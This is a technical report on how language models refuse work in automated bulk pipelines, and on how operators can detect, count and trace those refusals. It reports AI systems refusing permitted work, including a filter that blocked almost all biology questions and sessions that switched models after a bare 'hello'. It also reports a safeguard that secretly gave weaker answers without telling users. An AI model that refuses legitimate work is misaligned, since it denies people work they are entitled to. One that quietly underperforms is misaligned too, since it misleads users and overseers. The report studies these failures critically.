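# Correlated refusals in automated language-model pipelines: measuring, monitoring and guaranteeing reliability

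## What a template-wide refusal is and why an average hides it

A large language model is a computer program that answers written instructions with written text. Most people use one in a chat window, but hospitals, companies and public offices also run them in bulk through automated pipelines. An automated pipeline is a script that takes items from a database one after another, puts the same instructions around each, sends the combined text to a model and stores whatever comes back. It may handle millions of items without anybody reading the answers.

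A chat user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. A pipeline repeats the same instructions for every item, so if they trigger a refusal, either on their own or in combination with one kind of item, the model will refuse every affected item until somebody notices.

### The parts of a pipeline

Sorting incident reports in the Swedish region of Västmanland is a typical task for a pipeline. Health-care staff there file about 13,000 reports a year, 5–6% of them about medication errors, and each clinic sorts its own. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) wrote one set of instructions for OpenAI's model o4-mini to decide whether a report describes a medication error. On 200 further reports, the model agreed with two pharmacists in 192 cases. The team suggests building the method into the region's reporting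 system. In the simplest version, a job would process the day's new reports every night, and a pharmacist would open a table of medication errors in the morning without having seen any of the model's individual answers.

The prompt template is the part of each request that stays the same, and the record is the part that changes. *Exploratory Analysis of Nationwide Japanese Patient Safety Reports on Suicide* prints a short example. It contains a statement that the text describes an inpatient who attempted or died by suicide, a question about whether the patient had depressive symptoms beforehand, an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", and finally a slot for the text of one report. The report is the record, and everything outside the slot is the template. In larger systems, the template also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the request itself), a prescribed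 output format and descriptions of any tools the model may use.

The provider, the company that runs the model, usually sells a cheaper service for bulk work. The operator submits a batch job, which is a file of requests, and collects the answers later. *Batch processing*, Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, lists a limit of 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes per batch and a usual running time of under an hour. A million records therefore need at least ten batches. The answers end up in a downstream table, which analysts, pharmacists or other programs use.

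### Who refuses, and when a refusal is right

In a model refusal, the language model itself declines, either in its own words or through a status field in its reply. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) had sixteen models label short texts and reports that a typical refusal starts with "I cannot classify the text". Code that expects text will accept that sentence as an answer. Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024) describes a dresser on sale under a name that began with an apology and a mention of OpenAI's policy. A seller had probably used a chatbot to write the product names and not checked them.

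A classifier refusal comes from a separate safety filter that the provider runs alongside the model. The filter can block a request before the model starts to answer, or cut off an answer halfway. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records a case with o4-mini on Microsoft's Azure service, the same model and host as in Västmanland. When asked how to hunt down a human, the service returned an error code and a note about its content policy. Anthropic's filters produce no error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the operator receives a normal response with "refusal" in a status field, and in a batch job the refused request counts as "succeeded". Anthropic applies these filters to its most capable models and also to Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheap model it recommends for high-volume classification.

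Either kind can be a mistake. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues define a false refusal as the refusal of a safe request, often one that merely resembles an unsafe request or mentions a sensitive topic. For a pipeline operator, it is more practical to call a refusal false if the provider's rules permit the work.

In biology, the two tests can give different results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon and that honest and dangerous requests are often hard to tell apart. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter but kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design. In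 its tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers in place of Fable 5, by about 85%. The filter still blocks a toxicologist with an honest dataset, and under Anthropic's rules it is working correctly when it does.

A reliable pipeline can therefore still have some refusals. An operator can try to make false refusals rare, and can find out beforehand which records the provider intends to refuse, then send them elsewhere or disclose that they were left out.

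### The same average, two different risks

A pipeline might handle a million records a day with an average refusal rate of 0.1%. What the operator should expect on a given day depends on whether the refusals are independent, meaning that the refusal of one record carries no information about whether any other will be refused.

The expected number of refusals is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 a day. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count typically varies around that number, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. Almost every day would then have between 900 and 1,100 refusals.

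Now suppose that the model either refuses all of a day's 1,000,000 records or answers them all, and that something, such as a reworded instruction or an updated filter, triggers the refusal with probability 0.001. The expected number of refusals is still 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, but the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 31,600, a thousand times larger than if records were refused independently. The variance is a million times larger, a ratio that survey statisticians call the design effect.

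Each day, such a pipeline produces either no refusals or a million, never the average of 1,000. The operator cannot read the 0.1% rate off a year of logs either. There is about a 69% chance that the year passes without a refusal, which gives a measured rate of zero. If a single day fails, the measured rate is 1 in 365, or 0.27%.

Many real pipelines fall between these extremes. If the million records come from 100 customers with 10,000 each, and each customer's file fails or succeeds as a whole, the average is again unchanged.

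| What fails together (probability 0.001 each day) | Expected refusals per day | Standard deviation | What the days look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single records | 1,000 | 32 | About 1,000 refusals every day |
| One customer's 10,000 records | 1,000 | 3,160 | Nine days in ten have none; on most of the others one customer loses everything |
| The whole run | 1,000 | 31,600 | 999 days in 1,000 have none; on the remaining day everybody loses everything |

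Anthropic describes each request in a batch as "handled independently", which is true in the sense that one failed request does not hold up the rest. The outcomes can still be statistically dependent, because all 100,000 requests may use the same template, model and filter.

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,200 requests to translate or summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings and sent each one three times to every model they tested. Stable differences between requests accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, and chance from one run to the next accounted for the remaining 27%. If every request had carried the same risk of refusal, nearly all of the variation would have been chance. These results make it hard to defend treating refusals as coin tosses, because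 whether a request is refused depends mostly on its content. They do not give the correlation between two different records in an ordinary stream, since the experiment compared repeats of the same request and used only the 100 most severe passages from a larger pool.

Published averages hide the same clumping. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked their sixteen models to rate how offensive a text was from the viewpoint of various personas, the mean false-refusal rate was 14.7%. Ten of the models refused fewer than 4% of the requests and two refused more than three-quarters, so the mean was a poor guide to nearly all of them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later versions of some families refuse far less.

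In a more recent case, Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own mix of tests. Biology users encountered them on almost every question, and one disease-modelling researcher, quoted in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, encountered them on the first turn of essentially every session. These figures are compatible because each describes a different mix of requests. A pipeline for laboratory reports would have had the biologists' rate, and its operator could have learned almost nothing about that rate from Anthropic's average.

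### Scattered refusals, refused strata and refused runs

Scattered refusals affect records at random and do the least damage. In Västmanland, a rate of 0.1% would remove about 13 reports a year. Because the losses would be random, the share of medication errors among the remaining reports would hardly change, and the pharmacist would lose a little precision.

A stratum is a group of records that share a feature, such as topic, language, customer or source. If a template fails on every record in one stratum, the downstream table loses a category and its totals become biased. Suppose that 130 of the region's 13,000 yearly reports describe overdoses of strong painkillers, that all 130 are medication errors, and that the model refuses every one. The refusal rate is only 1%, but the yearly count of medication errors falls from about 715 to 585, a drop of 18%, and the missing cases are likely to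 be among the most serious.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two small Llama models had to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Across 118 variants of the set-up, the models refused 44% of the requests on average. The most common reason they gave was graphic accounts of injury, and slang containing a racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even where the speaker meant no insult. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central to the original study. Refusals removed up to 65% of some men's accounts.

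Models of that size are weak by current standards, so the 44% doesn't predict the refusal rate of a pipeline built today. The selectivity is harder to dismiss. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% depending on the model and dataset, and were highest on the dataset that contained the most names of ethnic and social groups. The provider of Fable 5, a far stronger model, chose a stratum to block.

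If a model refuses every record of one kind, and that kind makes up 1,000 of the million records processed each day, the daily total stays at 1,000 and varies less than it would if refusals were independent. A chart of the total then looks healthier than it would with random refusals, even though one category of data is missing every day.

A template-wide refusal affects all or nearly all of the records that go through one template. The first place to look for the cause is the text that every request shares. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), six models played a guessing game over a fixed block of up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. The Chinese provider Moonshot rejected three of the paragraphs: one about an activist detained in Hong Kong, one about Taiwan's navy and one about an intellectual who was the victim of a purge in China. Z.ai, another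 Chinese provider, rejected only the one about the activist. Every full-size request contained the whole block, so one rejected paragraph was enough to stop them all. A pipeline whose template includes reference texts or worked examples runs the same risk.

The shared text can trigger refusals even if it contains nothing sensitive. Anthropic warns that a "reasoning" or "thinking" field in the output format can trigger a filter against copying out the model's internal reasoning. In the Swedish project, o4-mini supplied detailed reasoning with every classification. If an operator moved a template like that to a Claude model, every report could be refused because of one field name, though a request for a short explanation would be acceptable.

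The code that processes the model's answers determines what the reader of the table sees the next morning. An empty table is alarming, but nobody will mistake it for data. It is worse if the program searches each answer for "Yes" and records everything else as "No". If the Japanese template produced only refusals, that program would report that no patient had shown any sign of depression that day.

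Anyone who runs a pipeline or relies on its output therefore needs answers to three questions. How often do refusals happen, counted by cause as well as by record? How soon would someone notice them, given that a batch of 100,000 requests can finish within an hour? And what can the operator promise the table's users when the provider can change its filter at any time, as Anthropic did in August 2026?

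## Detecting refusals in the output

An operator has to recognise refusals before counting them. Some carry a code from the provider that a program can check. Others look like ordinary answers: an apology in the answer field, a correctly formatted but meaningless value, a reply from a different model, or a reply that the provider has weakened without notice.

### A refused record in Anthropic's format

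Suppose that Västmanland's 13,000 yearly reports go to a Claude model in nightly batches of about 36, and that one night Anthropic's filter stops four of them. The result file still marks all 36 "succeeded", as it would in any Anthropic batch. Sending the reports one at a time would not make the refusals more visible, because a refusal by the filter arrives with HTTP code 200, which means that the server handled the request.Erroneous requests return codes from 400 to 499, and server failures return codes from 500 up, so a monitor that counts these errors shows none.

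The refusal appears only inside the reply, in the status field `stop_reason`. The field `content`, which normally holds the answer, is empty if the filter acted before the model began to write. A third field, `stop_details`, gives the policy area. Anthropic currently uses five: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms". Checking `stop_reason` catches every refusal, including those where the policy area is blank and a search for the five names would miss them.

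Code that reads only `content` may store a blank when the field is empty, which an analyst then reads as a "No". If the filter cut the model off partway, the field holds the start of an answer, and the code may find a "Yes" or "No" in it. Anthropic tells operators to discard these partial answers.

The easiest way to count refusals by cause is to group them by policy area. Forty refusals under "reasoning_extraction" suggest a problem with a phrase in the template, whereas forty under "bio" may come from the records. The policy area may also indicate how likely a refusal is to be a false positive. Anthropic charges for refusals under "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" even when the model has written nothing, because it measures few false positives in those areas. It does not charge for such refusals under "cyber" or "general_harms", which suggests that false positives are more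 common there.

A count of zero refusals under `stop_reason` doesn't rule out refusals, because the field records classifier refusals but not those the model writes itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier refusal sets `stop_reason`, a failed input check returns an HTTP 400 error, and a refusal in the model's own words arrives as standard text.

### The same event at four providers

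Other providers use different signals. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes the model's answer follow a schema, a list of named fields and permitted values. A refusal would not fit the schema, so it arrives in a separate `refusal` field. If a filter interrupts the answer, the `finish_reason` field has the value "content_filter".

Google's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes blocked requests from blocked answers. When Google blocks a request, the reply gives a `blockReason` and, as Google explains elsewhere, omits the part that would hold the answers. When Google blocks an answer, the reply includes that part, but with no text and a `finishReason` such as "SAFETY". According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *FinishReason*, the HTTP code for a blocked request is 200.

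According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked request to its Azure service fails with HTTP 400, while a blocked answer returns HTTP 200 with `finish_reason` set to "content_filter".

| Provider | A filter blocks the request | A filter blocks the answer | Visible in the error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is "refusal", content empty | `stop_reason` is "refusal", content may hold a fragment | No |
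| OpenAI | An error, such as "cyber_policy" on its cybersecurity models | `finish_reason` is "content_filter" | Blocked requests only |
| Google | `blockReason` is set, answers missing | `finishReason` is "SAFETY", "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" or similar, text missing | No |
| Microsoft | HTTP 400 with code "content_filter" | `finish_reason` is "content_filter", usually no text | Blocked requests only |

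These differences make error rates misleading when an operator changes provider. If an operator moved a template from Azure to Claude and the new filter blocked the same records, the recorded number of failed requests would fall to zero and the change would look like an improvement.

An HTTP 400 can also mislead engineers, because it usually means that a program has built a request incorrectly. dw-eastwind (2026), a developer writing on Microsoft's support forum, received one for a routine search for a gas detection tube while testing a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. A pipeline that records every 400 as "malformed input" would lose such products without counting a refusal.

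In batch jobs, Azure writes successful answers to one file and errors to another. The sample code in Microsoft's *Getting started with Azure OpenAI batch deployments* opens the error file only if there is no output file, so an operator who copied it would miss the errors in any batch where some requests succeeded. Each request has an identifier, so the operator can find missing answers by comparing the identifiers sent with those that came back with a usable answer. This works with any provider and catches every missing record, but it doesn't detect wrong answers.

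Some error codes can signal a problem that affects more than one record. For models that OpenAI rates as high-risk in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the error "cyber_policy" can mean a temporary loss of access, which can cover the whole organisation if its requests do not identify individual end users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 and later models first bring an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access. One customer's records could stop every template that an operator runs, so these errors need their own alert.

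Google's "OTHER" code covers several causes, and Google notes beside it that the service does not support all languages, so a multilingual pipeline should break that count down by language. On Azure, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only a note in the reply records this. A sudden fall in refusals may therefore be due to a filter outage, in which case refusals will return once the filter is working again.

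### An answer from a different model

A provider can also pass a blocked request to a fallback model. Anthropic does this when the operator asks for it, though not in batch jobs. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, automatically reroutes suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. In both systems the reply looks complete, and its `model` field shows which model wrote it.

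A pipeline should store that name with every record. Otherwise, one model might classify all the overdose reports and another all the rest, and an analyst could mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the reports. With Claude, a marker inside the answer also shows where one model took over from another, but it is missing when a later turn of the same conversation goes straight to the fallback model. The usage record lists the fallback model in both cases. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events, and alerting on the gap between the two counts.

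### Apologies and empty values

Status fields don't help when the refusal is in the answer itself. In a well-known example from January 2024, a dresser was listed on Amazon with an apology as its product name. A product name can be almost any text, so a check that the field wasn't empty would have passed it. The mistake became public because shoppers read product names, whereas an apology in an internal table might go unread.

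Similar text still reaches applications. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, April 2026) reports that an Azure model was answering ordinary requests for a medical appointment system and a job portal with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". Mujtaba had already set the filters for violence and self-harm to their least restrictive level. If the model itself was refusing, changing the filters could not have helped.

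Some programs fail in the opposite way and show nothing. Before the change *language_models*, the code editor Zed gave no feedback when Google blocked a user's request. Both examples come from interactive products, where a person was waiting for a reply and could complain. Nobody is waiting for replies during a nightly batch, which may be why public reports of refusals in bulk pipelines are harder to find.

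A fixed output format prevents apologies in the answer field, but it may also leave the model no way to refuse. If the schema for the Västmanland reports allowed only "true" and "false", a model that would otherwise refuse to process a report might have to choose one. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values if the input does not suit the task. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a specified sentence in such cases.

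A schema can also have separate values for "the report does not contain enough information" and "the model declines to classify this report". A single value such as "unknown" would mix incomplete reports with refusals. The operator can't be sure that a model will always use the right value, but a stratum where "unknown" suddenly becomes common is worth investigating.

### Answers weakened without notice

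In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that no status field could have revealed. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers found the safeguard on release day in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a provider describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card described it as "not visible to the user", whereas Fable 5's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity sent the user to another model and showed a notice.

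Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected more to the concealment than to the amount of traffic affected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about a day.

Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and mistakenly affect fewer honest users. Anthropic concluded that users should still know which safeguards apply to them. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would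 give a reason. The policy area "frontier_llm" now provides that reason.

An operator would have had little chance of noticing the original version. At 0.03%, it would have affected 300 records in a million, and even if all 300 answers had been wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. A random test of 200 records, the size of the Västmanland test, would have had about a one in seventeen chance of including an affected record. The effect would also have been concentrated in certain pipelines. A pipeline that summarised papers on training language models might have received weakened answers much of the time, and a hospital pipeline might have received none.

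Answers can become less useful without any concealment. OpenAI describes a training method for GPT-5 that drops the choice between complying and refusing, and reports that it makes the model more cautious with potentially unsafe content even when it does comply. This caution may be sensible in a chat, but in a pipeline it can produce a vague summary that a count of refusals would miss. Detecting this requires comparing answers with known correct ones, using test records from the sensitive strata.

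### How well programs recognise refusals in text

Detection is simple when the answer has a fixed form. If the only valid answers are "Yes" and "No", any other output is a failure, whether or not it is a refusal. Summaries, translations and explanations have no fixed form, so detecting refusals in them requires analyzing the text.

The detector that takes the least compute searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares phrase matching with WildGuard, a classifier that labels answers as refusals or not. The researchers collected answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, and three of them labelled every answer. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, WildGuard gave the same label as they did 96.3% of the time,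 and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time.

Those scores leave out the hardest cases. On all 450 answers, WildGuard matched the majority of the three people only 89.5% of the time. The two percentages imply that it agreed with the majority on about 17 of the 49 disputed answers. In one of these, the model told a user who asked how to annihilate bed bugs that it could not give specific pest-control advice, then offered general information. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal, so an operator should settle the definition before measuring a detector against it.

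Phrase matching can do much worse when the subject attracts warnings. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Its rules flagged answers containing phrases such as "I can't help", "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for". The last two might also appear in a helpful explanation of an attack. The rules agreed with people on 80.0% of a sample of 200 answers. They flagged 50.0% of the sample as refusals, compared with 35.0% for people.

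In a data pipeline, the records themselves cause further false alarms. A correct translation of a letter that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" matches the phrase list. An English list will also miss a refusal in Swedish.

A language model can instead judge whether an answer is a refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) used GPT-4o to sort answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, a distinction that a phrase list cannot make reliably. But the judge can also refuse. The same team studied a small Llama model that declined harmless tasks because of the text they contained. One of the study's example prompts asks for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Judging an answer about a violent record is a similar task.

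If the program counts every verdict other than "refusal" as a success, it will count a failed record as a success whenever the judge itself refuses. This is most likely in the strata where the first model also refused, so the detector would be weakest where the operator needs it most. The program should treat a missing verdict as a separate outcome. Showing the judge only the answer, without the original record, removes much of the sensitive text.

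### Correcting the count for the detector's mistakes

The operator can correct a refusal count if two properties of the detector are known. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it flags. Specificity is the share of real answers that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged records consist of real refusals that the detector caught and real answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

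Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1.0% of a million records. The true refusal rate is (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.56%. Of the 10,000 flagged records, about 5,030 are refusals and 4,970 are good answers. The detector misses about 560 other refusals. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, even at 99.5% specificity, because good answers outnumber refusals by almost 180 to one.

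The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.9%, the same count would imply a true rate of 1.0%, and at 99.0% it would imply no refusals at all. If the operator estimated specificity from 1,000 good answers and the detector wrongly flagged five of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.8% to 99.8%, so the true refusal rate could be anything from zero to 0.93%.

The formula also fails if the detector's error rates were measured on a different mix of records from the full set. The figures from Campbell and colleagues imply that, in their sample of 200, the rules caught 65 of 70 refusals and wrongly flagged 35 of 130 real answers. That is a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 73%. With that specificity, the rules should flag at least 27% of any large set of answers, even one without refusals. In the full set they flagged only 12.2%, so the formula gives a negative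 refusal rate.

The sample of 200 therefore cannot have been typical of the full set, although the team describes it as random. It may have contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, which would explain the round 50.0%. In that case, 65% of the flagged answers and 5% of the unflagged ones were refusals. Applying those shares to the full set gives a refusal rate of 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05, or 12.3%. The team took its check as a sign that its refusal rates were upper bounds, but under this explanation the overall rate was about right, because false alarms and missed refusals roughly cancelled out.

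Reading a sample of the flagged records is also more efficient for an operator than checking good answers. In the example with a million records, a person who read 300 randomly chosen flags would find about 150 real refusals, so roughly 50% of flags are genuine, give or take 6 percentage points. Multiplying the observed rate of 1.0% by this share and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives a true rate between about 0.50% and 0.62%, a much narrower range than checking 1,000 good answers gives.

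Only about one unflagged record in 1,800 is a missed refusal, so reading a few hundred would probably turn up none. To estimate the detector's sensitivity, the operator can instead collect known refusals from test runs and count how many it flags. The collection should include every language and sensitive topic in the stream, since a detector that flags 90% of refusals overall may flag none in a particular language or topic.

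## Finding what triggers the refusal: the template, the record or the two together

After counting refusals, an operator still has to find out what triggers them, and a simplified model of a safety filter helps. Suppose the filter gives every request a danger score and blocks those scoring above a limit *c*. If the template contributes *t* to the score and the record contributes *r*, the filter blocks the request when *t* + *r* > *c*.

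If *t* alone exceeds the limit, the filter blocks every record that goes through the template. If *r* alone exceeds it, the filter blocks that record in any template. If only the sum exceeds it, the filter blocks that kind of record in that template, although each passes when tested separately. Real filters and models don't add scores this neatly, but an operator still has to tell these cases apart, because rewriting a template may take an afternoon, while rewriting the records is usually not an option.

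### Why harmless text can trigger a refusal

Models learn to refuse from training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Most words in a harmful request are harmless, and the model can learn to associate those words with refusing too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Without the crime, it becomes a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally.

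The team took a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with harmless requests paired with answers. This training raised the model's refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests from 3.6% to 71.4%. The team then reworded the cleaned-up requests to see how far they had to move from the original. The model still refused 70.6% when the new version changed only the words and kept every object and action. Dropping one object or action lowered the rate to 64.3%, and dropping several lowered it to 45.4%. This suggests that replacing words with synonyms will do little for an operator, and that removing content is more promising.

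Resemblance to harmful examples can't explain every refusal. In a related test, the retrained model refused 96% of school maths problems, which have nothing in common with burglary. The rate fell to 1% when the team replaced the general harmless examples in the training mix with 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. Commercial developers train much larger models on more varied data, so these percentages won't apply to their models, but a weaker form of the effect may.

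Refusals depend on the task as well as the words in the text. Maskey and colleagues placed texts, many of them alarming, inside twelve different task instructions. The small Llama model they tested wrongly refused 36.7% of harmless requests to translate a sentence into Hindi and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label each word with its part of speech. The number of harmless requests per task ranged from 30 to 645, so differences between the texts may account for some of the variation in refusal rates.

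The same team found that the model's internal activity changed in much the same way across tasks when it refused harmful requests, but the change depended more on the task when it refused harmless ones. This contrast was much weaker in the Qwen and Gemma models the team also examined. A rewording that stops a translation template from triggering refusals may therefore do nothing for a template that extracts keywords.

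Sometimes the template contains an instruction to refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, attached a reminder about malware to the files that the model opened. According to rentierdigital.xyz, the reminder didn't explicitly say that the model should refuse only if a file was malware, and the model read it as two separate rules, to check for malware and not to modify any code. One developer who recorded the tool's traffic counted 10,040 copies of the reminder in 32 days, none of them attached to malware. A line such as "do not process sensitive content" in an operator's template could cause the same problem.

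Classifier refusals can depend on any part of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also deliberately sets the limit for blocking low, and describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks as a precaution. A few suspicious words in a template bring every record closer to that limit.

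### The "hello" case

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a GitHub report (number 66657) about a fault in Claude Code. He wrote that the filter was switching him to the older model Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session on my account" (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!" and the model had not opened any files or used any tools before the switch.

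According to hyrax.dev's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), the fallback happened in six sessions in a row. Anthropic had put the average rate at no more than 5% of sessions. If each session had carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of six in a row would have been 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. Something the sessions had in common almost certainly caused the fallbacks.

Famulare blamed the preamble, the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every request. It contains the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the names of any connected MCP servers, which are programs that give a model access to outside data. One of his servers was named `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`. hyrax.dev notes that a biology filter could take such names for epidemiology. If he is right, *t* was above the limit before he typed anything.

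The explanation fits Anthropic's description of what its filters check, but other evidence from the same month complicates it. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes a separate bug report, number 66587, in which a developer triggered the same switch by typing "hi", and several others reproduced it. If any of them had no disease-related tools, the server names can't be the whole cause. Perhaps Claude Code's standard preamble triggered the switch on its own. But then nearly every Claude Code session should have switched models, which is hard to reconcile with an average below 5% unless Claude Code accounted for very few sessions.

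The filter may also have changed between these reports. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist's question, "What is protein?", made the filter switch models on 10 June but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. A good test of Famulare's diagnosis would have been to send "hello!" repeatedly from his account while alternately connecting and disconnecting the disease-related servers.

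Famulare's explanation that the preamble triggered the refusals is plausible, but Anthropic did not confirm it in its statement to The Register. Claburn reports that a spokesperson acknowledged the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives for biological research. If a preamble were causing refusals in a pipeline, an operator could inspect the records for days without finding the cause.

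### A field called "reasoning"

Anthropic has documented the template text that causes one kind of refusal. Its policy area "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for a copy of the model's internal reasoning. The policy is meant to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output.

Many templates written for legitimate purposes include a similar request. An operator may add a "reasoning" field to the JSON output (JSON is a common text format for structured data) to make the model think before it answers or to show a reviewer why it chose a label. Anthropic also lists "trace" fields, scratchpad sections that the model fills in before its answer, and running logs of its reasoning as common causes. The wording can also be in a tool description or a skill (a reusable set of instructions), where someone who reads only the main prompt won't see it.

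Resending the records doesn't help because every request contains the field. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this policy area and tells operators to change the prompt.

The change to the template can be small. Anthropic allows requests for short explanations and for the evidence behind a result, so the Västmanland template could ask for the sentence in the report that mentions the medicine. A pharmacist could check that sentence more quickly than a page of reasoning. Operators who need the reasoning can get a summary of it through a separate setting. If the filter still blocks the reworded request, Anthropic asks operators to contact support with the request's identifier.

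### How much depends on the wording

An experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gives a reason not to conclude from these cases that the template is usually to blame. They gave sixteen models three tasks, with nine paraphrases of each instruction and fifteen personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", whose view the model had to take. The models refused 1.37% of requests on average when they had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, 5.64% when they rated politeness and 14.68% when they rated offensiveness. On offensiveness, the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 87.36%. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and the persona, and the wording affected them least.

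The result suggests that merely rephrasing an instruction won't change refusals much on average. It doesn't rule out the rest of the template as a trigger, which in a pipeline includes the task and the persona. It also can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the texts, because each task came with its own set of texts.

The average also hides large effects in opposite directions, because the same change in wording can reduce one model's refusals and increase another's. Six of the nine paraphrases contained the sentence "Only answer with the label." Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness requests without that sentence and 17.3% overall, which implies that it refused almost none of the requests that contained it. Gemma2-9B behaved similarly, refusing 39.7% without the sentence and 13.2% overall. Llama2-7B refused more often when the sentence was present, at about 84%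 by the same calculation, compared with 60.9% without it.

Part of the difference may come from how the team counted refusals. Its program treated any answer that began with "No," as a refusal. Some of the paraphrases asked whether a particular person would call a text offensive, and "No, …" is a reasonable answer to that. The sentence about labels would have prevented such answers, so some of the refusals it seemed to eliminate may have been ordinary answers.

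All sixteen were small or medium-sized open models that are now at least two years old. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested more recent models on biology prompts, using a baseline framing and four alternatives, and collected 180 responses from each model for each framing.

| Model | Refused in the baseline framing | Lowest and highest rate across the five framings |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% to 86.7% |
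| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% to 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% to 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% to 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% to 100% |

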